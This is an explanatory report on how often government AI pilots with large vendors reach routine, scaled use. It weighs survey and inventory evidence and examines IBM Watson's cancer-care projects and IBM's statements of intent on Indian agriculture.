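# Why government AI pilots with large vendors rarely scale

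## What it means for a pilot to scale, and how often pilots do

Governments get much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies and usually try a system out before depending on it. Hospitals have tried software that recommends cancer treatments. Agriculture departments have tried tools that advise farmers, and since chatbots became common, civil servants in many countries have tried assistants that summarise documents and draft letters. Officials, auditors and researchers have long complained that few such trials turn into services that people use every day. How accurate this complaint is depends on what counts as a trial and as a service.

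A pilot is a limited trial of a system with real users, which an agency runs before deciding on wider use. Production is routine use of the system, with its own budget, support and accountable owner. Scaling means moving from a pilot to production across most of the places or people the system is for. An agency can put a tool into production without scaling it, for example if one tax office uses it daily and the other sixty never do. Much of the disagreement about how often pilots succeed comes from people measuring production but calling it scaling.

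Partnerships between a government and a large technology company often begin with a statement of intent, a signed announcement of cooperation that usually binds neither side to pay or deliver. Governments buy goods and services through a separate formal process, called procurement, so a minister can sign a statement of intent without buying anything.

### From agreement to routine service

In a hypothetical case, a national pensions office with forty branches receives thousands of letters a day. A large vendor offers it a tool that reads each letter and drafts a reply for a clerk to check. The two sides sign a statement of intent but have not yet agreed on a price.

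Clerks in two branches then try the tool on real letters for three months, with the vendor's engineers on hand. The evaluation should establish whether replies went out faster, whether they contained more or fewer mistakes, and what the clerks did with any time they saved. The office can answer those questions only if someone recorded the speed and error rate before the trial began.

After a successful pilot, an office needs a budget to scale the tool. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that US agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers. They therefore have to forecast what AI will be able to do that far ahead. A pensions office on the same schedule could finish a successful trial and then wait more than a year for money that nobody had known to request.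 Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete, or far behind newer systems, before it reaches scale.

Once it has money, the office needs a contract. It must describe what it is buying, and the vendor that ran the trial may have to compete for the work. Engineers then integrate the tool with the office's own records, which clerks in the two trial branches may have copied across by hand. Those records often sit in a legacy system, an old computer system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change. Finally, support staff have to train the clerks in the other thirty-eight branches, answer the phone when the tool fails, and check that its drafts still follow the law after parliament changes the pension rules.

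The order of steps from pilot to service varies by agency, and some agencies sign a contract before the trial. A trial tests little besides the tool, so the office learns almost nothing about whether funding will arrive, whether the contract will hold up, or whether the tool will connect to the old records. A pilot can therefore succeed on every measure used and still leave the office hardly closer to running a service.

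### Stopped, faded or expanded

Governments run pilots to find out whether something works, and sometimes it doesn't. If the clerks in the two branches spend longer correcting the drafts than they used to spend writing letters, the pensions office should end the trial, publish what it learned and keep its money. *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, endorses starting experiments small, partly on the grounds that failures are inevitable and small experiments let them happen quickly and teach something. A government whose pilots all scaled would probably be testing only what it already knew to work, or ignoring its own results.

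A pilot that ends because of evidence has done its job. A pilot that fades out without a decision is much more worrying. The trial period ends, the engineers leave, the official who championed the tool changes jobs, and nobody records whether it worked, so the next agency with the same idea has no results to learn from.

Pilots that fade out are hard to count because they leave few records, and from outside they can look the same as working services whose owners never wrote about them. The OECD tried to follow up on AI projects it had described in earlier publications and found few updated reports on the results of pilots or the state of systems already in use. Researchers who want to know whether a project is still running mostly have to check whether a public version still opens, or look for press releases, news coverage and talks.

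A pilot can also expand without evidence that it works, and this tends to be mistaken for success. The OECD warns that governments with poor monitoring may scale up approaches that earlier trials had already disproved. A fast expansion doesn't prove that evidence was lacking. Australia began a closed trial of GovAI, an AI tool for its civil service, on 5 May 2025 and offered access to all federal civil servants on 31 August. Four months is enough to learn whether people use and like a tool, but it is a short time to learn whether their work has improved. Still, a government might reasonably widen access to a low-risk tool on evidence of use and satisfaction alone.

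Gaps in the US record are harder to excuse because federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. For any "high-impact" use, where the system's output is the main basis for an outcome, they must also report on testing before launch, monitoring, appeals and other matters. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information. Some agencies may have done the tests and failed to report them, but people outside those agencies still can't tell which systems were deployed on their merits.

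### Heeks's estimate

The most quoted failure rate for government technology predates modern AI by two decades and concerns e-government, the use of computers and networks in public administration. Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) gives his definitions. A total failure is a system that an agency never put into use or abandoned immediately. In a partial failure, the agency missed major goals or the system had significant undesirable effects. In a success, most of the groups involved attained their major goals without such effects.

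The numbers are a specialist's judgement. The Manchester project behind the estimate collected more than thirty newly commissioned cases from around the world and ran an email list for practitioners. Its summary page, *Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects*, which a 2011 blog post reproduces, gives the split as approximate. The commissioned cases were not a random sample of projects, and nobody could have drawn one in 2003. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, wrote that estimating the proportions was "not easy", chiefly for lack of evidence, since even aid donors rarely seemed to produce evaluation reports. The firmest count in that paper is of two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes among eleven African projects, which is too small a sample to support a percentage for the continent, let alone for the developing world.

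According to the Communication Initiative's summary of an earlier paper by Heeks, about a fifth to a quarter of information-system projects in industrialised countries are total failures, and Heeks thought it "not unrealistic" to expect a higher rate in developing countries. The 35% figure is consistent with that expectation but does not confirm it.

Later writers dropped the caution. *Improved Service Delivery and Cost Effective Framework for e-Governance in India* (2013) presents the same three percentages as a fact about India. *The critical factors affecting E-Government adoption* (2014), a study of Vietnam, credits them to the World Bank's chief information expert. A reader who saw all three versions might mistake them for independent estimates. A 2003 United Nations report was more careful, attributing a range of 60 to 80% to "some analysts" and adding that data on failures were very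 limited.

Even if the split were exact, it would not measure how often pilots scale. Under Heeks's definitions, a trial that an agency sensibly ended after three months would probably count as a total failure, because the agency abandoned the system at once. A system that runs in every district but annoys half its users could count as a partial failure. Heeks also counted as partial failures what he called sustainability failures, projects that work at first but that their owners later abandon. In South Africa's North-West Province, for instance, the government set up touch-screen kiosks in remote villages. People welcomed the kiosks but stopped using them because they had no updated or local content, and officials removed them within a year.

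Whether a project counts as a success can also change over time. Britain spent £12.4 billion on a national computer programme for its health service. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* classed the programme as a partial failure, but acknowledged that people might call it a success three, five or ten years later.

Only the general direction of the estimate holds up. Heeks reviewed several multi-project studies besides his own, including one of World Bank computer projects in African governments, and they all pointed to frequent failure. He attributed this mainly to the gap between what a system's designers assumed and the actual conditions in the offices that received it.

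### Pilots in the OECD and British evidence

The broadest evidence on AI itself comes from lists of projects. The OECD, drawing on several of these lists and on years of meetings with officials, concluded that most government AI efforts remain in exploratory or pilot phases. Its strongest evidence is a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 cases of public-sector AI in the European Union, 58% of which were still planned, in development or in a pilot.

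By contrast, 70% of the cases in a database for Latin America and the Caribbean were implemented. The OECD attributes the difference to how the cases were collected. Researchers built the database from public information, and agencies publicise working services more than plans. The OECD's own collection also leans towards finished projects, because its staff tended to choose cases with more public information. Most of the cases it analysed had got past the pilot stage, but most of the implemented ones had not spread beyond the office or process they started in. The OECD notes that spreading was not always the goal.

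All these lists show projects at a single point in time, so they can't give the rate at which pilots become services. If an agency doubled its list of AI projects every year and each pilot took two years, three quarters of the list would be pilots at any given time, even if every pilot succeeded. Lists can also make the success rate look better than it was if agencies quietly delete failed pilots. The OECD found that the implemented share had risen in the Commission's latest rounds, which fits the idea that some of the pilots were just too new to have been implemented. It also thought that implementation should be further along, because most of the projects used older and better-understood techniques than generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

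In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the Committee of Public Accounts, which examines public spending for the UK House of Commons, concluded that there were "few examples of successful at-scale adoption across government". It also concluded that the responsible department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had no systematic way of gathering lessons from pilots. Yet in a survey by the National Audit Office, the state's independent auditor, 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning AI tools.

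That survey comes from a March 2024 audit report, and two and a half years is a long time in this field. The committee noted newer activity, such as tools for taking minutes and analysing responses to public consultations, but still found little evidence of adoption at scale. It could not calculate the share of pilots that scaled, because there was no central record of pilots and how they ended. It asked the Department to set up a way of gathering and sharing evaluations, warning that departments might otherwise pay for the same experiment several times. The OECD quotes the committee's finding as its main British example, so the two sources are not independent evidence about Britain.

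### The 95% figure

In August 2025 the business press widely covered *The GenAI Divide*, a report by researchers at NANDA, a project of the MIT Media Lab. The report reached most readers as the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and examined 300 publicly known AI deployments.

The definition of success matters more than the sample. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gives the report's finding that only one in twenty of the pilots that companies had integrated into their work was producing value worth millions, and that most of the others had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year fits neither group, and a useful pilot whose savings nobody measured counts as a failure. Fortune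 described a different test, rapid revenue growth.

The 5% also appears as a share of organisations. *State of AI Report by MIT*, a digest by the consultancy Rossman Partners, reports that 60% had evaluated AI systems built for business use, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. If those percentages share a base, one in four organisations that ran a pilot reached production, which is poor but much better than one in twenty. About 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose chatbots, compared with the 5% that had a business system in production.

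It is unclear whether the percentages share a base. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), a critique from a technology research firm, objected that the chart behind the number gave no sample sizes and did not explain how its groups related to one another. Investors nevertheless took the MIT NANDA report as a judgment on AI as a whole and sold shares. Fortune (2025) said in a second article, three days after its first, that this reading went beyond the research.

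The 95% figure is of little use for judging government pilots, because the study covered businesses, from small firms to large enterprises, and measured success by money made. The hypothetical pensions office has no revenue to increase, so a tool that halved the wait for a reply would help pensioners without adding to any profit. Companies also do not have to wait for a legislature to approve their budgets or run a public competition before they buy. Governments might turn pilots into services more or less often than companies do, and the 95% figure cannot show which.

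In 2024, Deloitte surveyed commercial and government organisations in 14 countries. According to the OECD, the survey found that "a significant number" of respondents in both sectors had moved fewer than a third of their generative AI experiments into full production. "A significant number" could be well short of a majority, and respondents were describing their own work, but the two sectors look similar on this question.

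### Counting use cases

The strongest evidence against the claim that government AI pilots rarely scale seems to come from the United States. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases, meaning the purposes for which they use or plan to use AI. Brookings counted more than 3,600 use cases in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. That implies roughly 700 in 2023 and 2,100 in 2024.

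Part of that growth comes from better reporting. The White House budget office clarified its instructions in 2024 and again in 2025, and the number of agencies taking part rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. Brookings thinks real expansion accounts for some of the rest. Five large agencies listed more than half of all entries in each of the three years. In 2025 the average large agency listed 211 use cases, the average midsize agency 48 and the average small one five.

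Each entry in the inventory contains very little information. A transcription tool for one team and a system that helps decide benefit claims across the country each count as one entry, and the total doesn't show how many people use them, what they cost or whether they work. Agencies write their own entries, and some offices are unsure what to include. Nearly 60% of the entries that list a stage are in pilot or pre-deployment, close to the European share.

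Some of those pilots are bound to be recent. If the list grew by 69% in a year, at least two fifths of the 2025 entries were not on it in 2024, though some of them describe older systems that agencies had not reported before. A more troubling problem is that few projects can be tracked from one year to the next. Many entries carry no stable identifier, and Brookings could link only a little over 1,000 use cases across the two inventories by matching agencies and names. That leaves about half of the 2024 list unaccounted for. Agencies may have renamed those projects, merged them, stopped them for good reasons or let them fade, and the public record does not show which.

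It is therefore too strong to say that pilots rarely reach production. Around four in ten listed projects in both the European and the American data have got past the pilot stage, though the deletion of dead pilots inflates that share by an unknown amount. The claim that pilots rarely scale is better supported. The British committee found few examples of scaling, and the OECD found that most implemented systems stayed where they began. Both findings are judgements by people who looked for scaled systems, and neither includes a rate.

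None of these lists isolates the projects that governments run with the largest technology companies. The closest data are the American records of who built each system, which cover fewer than half of the 2025 entries. Among projects not yet deployed, agencies' own staff and outside contractors had built roughly equal shares. Among fully deployed projects, contractors had helped build 72%. Brookings suggests that agencies may recently have become more able to build systems themselves, or that they may manage a prototype alone but need a vendor to make it work at scale. Contractors range from small software firms to global ones, so the data cannot show how the largest companies compare. Nothing in the data suggests that bringing in a company keeps a pilot from reaching production.

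## IBM Watson in cancer care: claims sold before they were tested

The lists of AI projects do not show why any particular project stalled. A Texas state hospital's attempt to build an AI cancer adviser with IBM can help explain this, because auditors examined it contract by contract. IBM also sold a similar product to public and private hospitals abroad, and researchers published more than two dozen studies of that product.

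IBM built Watson to answer questions posed in ordinary English on the American television quiz Jeopardy!, and in 2011 it beat two of the show's most successful champions. It searched a large store of text, generated many candidate answers and ranked them by how well the text supported each one. This method suits a quiz, because every question has one agreed answer and the engineers had thousands of old questions to practise on. It often does not suit cancer care. When a tumour has persisted through several rounds of chemotherapy, for example, specialists may disagree about what to do next, and there may be no trial that settles the matter.

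IBM went on to use the Watson name for products in banking, manufacturing, farming and medicine. It had reasons to hurry, since by 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row and the company valued the health-care market at $200 billion. Both figures come from Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. The investigation is also the fullest account of how IBM's main cancer product worked.

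### The two cancer products

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is a public hospital in the University of Texas System. It signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012, and the project launched publicly sixteen months later (The Texas Tribune, 2013). The planned product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, would read a patient's records alongside medical literature and research data, suggest treatments, and find clinical trials for the patient. MD Anderson wanted oncologists in community hospitals to use it so that their patients would get the same standard of care as patients in Houston.

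MD Anderson paid for the research and would have owned the result. The technology commentator Thomas Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, quotes a contract clause requiring the hospital to pay IBM about a third of the value it gained from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month, if the pilot became fully operational. The two sides agreed to these terms before anyone knew whether the pilot would work.

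IBM developed the other product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a private hospital in New York. A nurse or doctor types in the details of a case, unless the hospital has paid to link the system to its records. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering these details. The user then clicks "Ask Watson" and sees treatments in three groups: green for recommended, orange for options to consider and red for not recommended. The system also shows supporting journal articles. IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products the hospital bought.

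A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering determined Watson's recommendations. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that IBM had loaded nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015, which made it easy to misunderstand where the advice came from. STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer, where three oncologists and five IBM engineers went through clinical scenarios and decided which treatments should be green, orange or red. The doctors had very little evidence on patients whose cancer had persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy, but they still chose colours for them. In later sessions the team would add real cases from the hospital, but only to reinforce the doctors' preferences. Nobody trained the system on whether patients had lived or died.

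Training of this kind can usefully spread the judgement of good specialists to places that lack them. It cannot produce new knowledge about cancer, although an IBM sales representative promised "even new approaches" to treatment. It also ties the advice to one hospital. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, acknowledged this and called it "a very unapologetic bias". Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, said the amount of data removed the bias, but IBM later claimed she had meant Watson in general. Some customers were clearly confused. A medical director at Jupiter told patients that the system gave them "a worldwide consultation".

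The product was also slow to expand and update. After nearly six years of development, it covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, after one conference presentation. The trainers could not update Watson that quickly because each change required new literature and new cases.

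### The review of the MD Anderson project

The University of Texas System's auditors completed a special review of the Houston project on 31 January 2017, according to the System's *Annual Audit Report*. They put the cost at $62.1 million. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* notes that this covers only payments to outside firms, not staff time, computers or administration. Ars Technica reported that about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for the product.

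MD Anderson made most of these agreements without competition. The auditors examined six non-competitive purchases worth $51.4 million in total. According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, two of them lacked the required formal justification and approval, and someone without authority had signed a change order on another contract. The hospital set some fees just below the level that required approval from the Board of Regents, the university's governing board. It also spent donations that had not yet arrived, leaving the project with an $11.59 million deficit.

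The auditors also found that the hospital paid invoices whether or not the contractors had delivered the work. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted this but wrote that goals shift in research, and that the original contracts had often become "moot in terms of specified deliverables". The project began with one group of blood cancers, myelodysplastic syndromes, then added five types of leukaemia and later lung cancer, and MD Anderson extended its contract with IBM twelve times. But McRaven also conceded that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised milestones, so the hospital could not establish what it had been owed for the $62 million it had spent.

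In 2016, while the project was growing, MD Anderson replaced its own records system, ClinicStation, with a commercial one called Epic, and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to read the new format. McCallion (2017), in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, notes that this left it with only out-of-date data. Cancer doctors told the auditors that an internal test on lung cancer had reached nearly 90% accuracy, but that they could not resume testing until someone connected the system to Epic and updated its information on drugs and trials.

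The hospital's technology department might have prevented this, but it was not in charge. Lynda Chin, the cancer researcher who led the project, regarded it as research and did not submit it for the department's approval. She told the auditors that the technology managers had never asked her to, which she took as agreement. She also questioned the auditors' objectivity. She was married to the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho, who resigned soon after the review came out.

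IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016. No doctor had used the system to treat patients, and no hospital outside MD Anderson had piloted it. IBM and the university agreed that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". IBM nevertheless told Forbes that the project had been a success and "likely could have been deployed" if MD Anderson had taken it forward, which is consistent with that assessment only if taking it forward meant much more work.

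IBM's other defence was sound. An IBM executive told the trade publication BioWorld that the review "was not an assessment of the technology". The auditors had written this too, because an outside consultant was examining the technology. The review is therefore strong evidence about the hospital's purchasing process but weak evidence about the product. The 90% figure does not make up for this, since it came from an internal test on data the hospital had since replaced.

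### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Far more evidence has been published on Watson for Oncology, and nearly all of it measures concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of a panel of doctors. Many hospitals have such a panel, often called a tumour board, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss a case and choose a treatment. In a typical study, researchers take patients the board has already discussed, enter the same details into Watson, and check which colour it gives the treatment the board chose.

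Manipal Hospitals, a private chain in India, reported some of the highest agreement rates: 93% for breast cancer, 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects these figures alongside Thai results of about 80% across 590 cases. The breast cancer study, with 638 patients, was one of the two largest. At Ruijin Hospital, a public hospital in Shanghai, agreement was 91% across 250 patients with bowel cancer but 72% for those with stage II rectal cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

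Rigshospitalet, a public hospital in Copenhagen, decided not to buy Watson because its doctors agreed with the system in about 33% of cases. This is the lowest agreement rate known to have determined whether a hospital bought it. The hospital did not publish the study, so outsiders cannot tell what its doctors counted as agreement.

Watson's rate of agreement with doctors depends heavily on what researchers count as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea with 2,463 patients, none of them randomised trials. Seven of the studies, with 1,738 patients, reported every category. Watson marked the board's choice green for 55% of those patients, orange for another 29% and red for nearly 10%, and did not list it at all for 6%. A hospital could therefore truthfully report either 84% or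 55% agreement from the same patients, depending on whether it counted orange as a match. The paper's headline rate is 81.5%, but its counts by cancer stage add up to 84%, so the headline is probably an arithmetic slip.

South Korean results look weaker, and they come mostly from a private buyer, Gachon University Gil Medical Center. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the charts of patients whom Gil's panel saw between November 2016 and April 2017. Across its 69 patients and 656 from another Korean study of colon cancer, the panels chose Watson's green option only 47% of the time, based on the counts in the meta-analysis. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) also compared the Gil panel's choices with Watson's, for 65 patients with advanced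 stomach cancer. In that study and a Chinese one combined, the panels chose a green or orange option for just 18 of the 43 patients at the most advanced stage.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review from July 2026, covers 26 studies of the product, and their concordance rates still range from 23.2% to 95.83%. Concordance tended to be lower for advanced disease, for older patients and in places where the recommended drugs were hard to get.

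Many of the people who measured concordance also had a stake in the result. When STAT investigated in 2017, every study but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. This continued in later research. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a Thai study, lists co-authors from IBM Watson Health and from Bumrungrad, a private hospital in Bangkok that used the product. Joint authorship does not make the numbers wrong, but it makes an embarrassing result less likely to be published, and the Danish result never was.

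### Why agreement is not benefit

Suppose Watson's advice matches the board's choice for 90 patients out of 100. Those 90 get the treatment they would have got anyway, so the system may have saved their doctors some time but cannot have improved their care. Any medical benefit has to come from the other ten, and with 100% agreement there would be none. Either the board or Watson might be right about those ten, but a concordance study cannot show which because it counts the board's choice as correct.

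Low scores are hard to interpret too. Leif Jensen, who directed the cancer centre at Rigshospitalet, thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large European ones. Researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. In China the main reason for disagreement was cost. The recommended treatments were not necessarily medically worse, but they were often no use to the doctors who received the recommendations, which was a good enough reason for the Danish hospital to reject Watson.

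A vendor can also raise concordance without making a system more useful. Bumrungrad's doctors follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, so the hospital added its own treatments to Watson. The doctors then complained that its recommendations repeated what they had just taught it.

The best argument for concordance is that a system that reliably matches a panel can stand in where there is no panel. S.P. Somashekhar of Manipal said that his board of 20 doctors could discuss only one case in six, and that Watson gave much the same answers in seconds. This would justify a purchase if the patients the board didn't discuss resembled those it did, and if the board's choices were good. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which Bumrungrad's owners controlled, had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. Patients there may have gained more than patients anywhere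 else, but nobody on staff had the training to notice if Watson made a mistake.

Only a comparison of patients, such as a trial in which some doctors see Watson's advice and others do not, could show whether the advice improves patients' outcomes. IBM had run no such trial by 2017. Andrew Norden, a senior doctor at IBM's health division until that August, said that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, because their value was obvious. The analogy is poor because a person who falls from an aeroplane without a parachute almost always dies, whereas cancer patients without Watson still have doctors, and a trial would measure how much the software adds. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor, said IBM had commercial reasons not to run a trial. Regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one, hospitals were buying Watson without one, and a disappointing result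 would have hurt the company.

Studies of past records cost less than trials but are easier to get wrong. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined whether agreement between Watson and doctors was linked to prognosis for stomach cancer patients at a hospital in Qingdao, China. Doctors tend to depart from standard advice when a patient is old, frail or very ill. If such patients die sooner, following Watson will appear to prolong life even if it has no effect.

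### The 2018 documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on two-year-old documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson for Oncology (summarised in Fortune, 2018). According to the documents, the errors resulted from incomplete training, because IBM's engineers and the New York doctors had used hypothetical patients instead of real ones. No patients had been harmed.

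IBM replied that this was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said that the product now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics tools. But the documents' age is a weak defence, because IBM was already selling Watson for Oncology when they were written. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital, a public hospital in South Korea, also noticed a similar problem more recently. He said in 2017 that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Doctors normally reserve taxanes for patients whose cancer has. The study Watson cited in support was of patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and the software could not show Kang why it had made the recommendation.

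Invented patients can be useful for training, since a made-up case can record what a specialist would do in a given situation. But they are a poor way to find mistakes, because the people who invent them choose which complications to include, and real patients have others. IBM could have found many of those complications by running the system on past records from several foreign hospitals before selling it there.

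By then Watson Health was shrinking. Its managers had just cut back a business that sold hospitals tools for managing payment contracts, citing soft demand and changes to American health law, and had laid off an undisclosed number of staff, according to Healthcare Dive. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Weak technology or careless buying

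Watson's defenders blame the customer. Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, argued that the technology was solving problems and improving every year, and that the Texas project closed because of contracting problems. Dinsmore does not admire the project, but he also attributes its failure to management, and to a lack of demand. The hospital started with a disease that accounted for only about 300 of its cases a year, and Chin told the auditors that outside hospitals had shown little interest.

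Chin gave STAT more technical reasons: the software struggled to read the shorthand and mistakes in medical records, and even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which treatments suited whom. Dinsmore doubts that the records were decisive, because after working with them for a year and a half, the team asked the Board of Regents for another $14 million to add five types of leukaemia. He thinks it would probably not have done so if the problem were insurmountable. But teams in trouble often ask for more money and a wider scope, and this one documented its milestones so poorly that its optimism is not good evidence of progress.

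Careless buying explains much of what went wrong at MD Anderson in Houston. The hospital changed its goals repeatedly, kept its technology department largely out of the project, and replaced its records system without adapting the project to the new one. It got nothing it could use, while IBM's partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering, which began at around the same time, produced something IBM could sell. With better management, MD Anderson would probably have had a working pilot, or ended the project sooner and at lower cost.

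Hospital mismanagement explains much less about Watson for Oncology. No auditor has found comparable faults at Jupiter, Manipal or Bumrungrad, yet after three years of sales just over 50 hospitals had agreements to use the product. Doctors in Denmark, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Thailand said its advice reflected American practice and needed adjusting. Even a well-run hospital would have had this problem, because IBM chose to train the system on one hospital's preferences.

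IBM also made the technology hard to judge by promising so much. MIT Technology Review wrote that the company and MD Anderson had both inflated expectations, and that IBM had given Forbes the impression in 2013 that Watson was already tackling clinical trials. A buyer in 2012 could not have asked for proof that the Oncology Expert Advisor worked, because it did not exist yet, but could have tied each payment to a result specified in writing. Buyers of Watson for Oncology had a finished product they could try on their own past patients. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a 2018 protocol for testing Watson for Oncology, argues that hospitals should evaluate such tools before using them routinely, but dozens of hospitals already had the product by then.

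Public ownership does not explain which buyers were careful. The Texas hospital and Rigshospitalet were both public, and the private hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology did so without any trial showing that patients benefited. The Texas losses are well known partly because the University of Texas published its auditors' work. Private hospitals rarely publish such reviews, so outsiders would probably never have heard if one of them had spent as badly.

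## Agreements with no budget or buyer: AI for Indian farming

MD Anderson had contracts with IBM, though nobody could later establish what the company owed it. IBM's agreements on Indian agriculture, signed with the government's policy think-tank in 2018 and the agriculture ministry in 2019, were only statements of intent.

Before buying a system, officials normally have to decide what it must do, who will pay for it after the trial, what result would justify continuing, and which office would then run it. A statement of intent involves no purchase, so they can put off these decisions, and nothing requires the two sides to make them later.

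### Ten districts in seven states

On 4 May 2018 the think-tank NITI Aayog agreed with IBM to develop a model that would predict crop yields and give farmers advice in real time. *NITI Aayog, IBM to employ AI in agriculture* (2018), an article on IndBiz, a government site that promotes Indian business, lists seven states that would share ten pilot districts: Assam, Bihar, Jharkhand, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. The government had chosen the districts from its "aspirational" list, which the journalist Mukesh Ranjan described as 115 places far below the national average on measures such as health and education.

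The scope was very wide for a first phase, covering crop monitoring, early warning of pests and disease, weather advice, satellite data and mobile apps as well as yield prediction. The overall goal, according to the official statement in Business Standard's *NITI Aayog ropes in IBM to use AI in agriculture* (2018), was to raise farmers' incomes, which the government had promised to double by 2022.

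Nobody could have tested a system against that goal in one season, because rainfall and crop prices also affect farmers' incomes. A testable requirement might have been to predict each district's wheat yield eight weeks before harvest, more accurately than the average of the last five harvests would. Anyone with the harvest figures could then have checked the predictions.

It was also unclear who would run the service. IBM was to supply the data and the platform, while NITI Aayog would bring in other organisations to get the advice to farmers. NITI Aayog advises governments and does not run a farm advice service, and Indian states are mainly responsible for agriculture. The announcements list the seven states as locations, not as signatories. T. Haque, a senior adviser at NITI Aayog, told Ranjan that government officials and private advisers would issue the advice once the model existed.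 So most of the people who would have had to use the model every day worked for organisations that had not signed the agreement.

Haque also said that IBM's model would bring together scattered data on soil, weather, pesticides and fertilisers, and that the real benefits would come only if farmers could easily use it. Both problems remained after the agreement ended. NITI Aayog's *Reimagining Agriculture*, a 2025 roadmap, lists siloed data and farmers' lack of trust among six barriers to spreading farm technology, along with missing physical infrastructure, fragmentation, and shortages of skilled people and capital. The roadmap does report progress on data through AgriStack, a government system that links farmers' identity numbers, village maps and crop surveys.

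### One free season in three districts

The agriculture ministry's July 2019 agreement with IBM was better defined. According to Indian Cooperative, a news site, IBM would use its Watson Decision Platform for Agriculture to provide weather forecasts for individual farms and soil-moisture estimates for villages. The free pilot covered Bhopal in Madhya Pradesh, Rajkot in Gujarat and Nanded in Maharashtra for one kharif (monsoon crop) season.

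This agreement had a named product, a narrow task and an end date. The ministry was also a plausible long-term owner, since it runs national farm programmes. But the announcement included no accuracy target for the forecasts, no measure of whether farmers used less water or grew more, and no information about what would happen after the season. Because the trial was free, the ministry could not learn from it what a national service would cost.

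The timing made a useful evaluation harder. The monsoon usually reaches most of India by July, so many farmers had probably decided what to plant before the two sides signed, though advice on watering could still help them. The ministry had almost no time to record how farmers managed without the forecasts. A single season is also a weak test of any weather product, because a system that does well in an ordinary year may miss a drought.

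### No published results

A web search for the results of either project finds only the announcements. An account may exist in the ministry's annual reports or in internal files at the ministry or IBM. The pilots could have gone well and led to nothing for lack of money, gone badly, or barely started. The lack of a published result does not make any of these more likely than the others.

NITI Aayog's 2025 roadmap gives a pilot in the state of Telangana as its example of AI helping farmers. The pilot provided more than 7,000 chilli growers with AI-based advice, quality testing and online sales. The roadmap reports that in one season yields rose 21%, prices rose 11% and the use of inputs such as fertiliser fell 9%. These claims are more specific than the 2018 goals, but the roadmap does not compare the growers with similar farmers outside the pilot, and the weather and the chilli market can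 change yields and prices by that much in a season. The pilot also combined three services, so the figures cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI.

### In defence of statements of intent

Signing such agreements can still be sensible. An agency that had to budget for every experiment might wait more than a year to try something, as American agencies often do. A statement of intent lets it start in the current season, using little more than its officials' time. The officials may also learn things they would not learn from a sales presentation. By trying to predict yields in ten poor districts, they would quickly find out which records were missing. Local officials could also check a season of village soil-moisture estimates against the soil itself.

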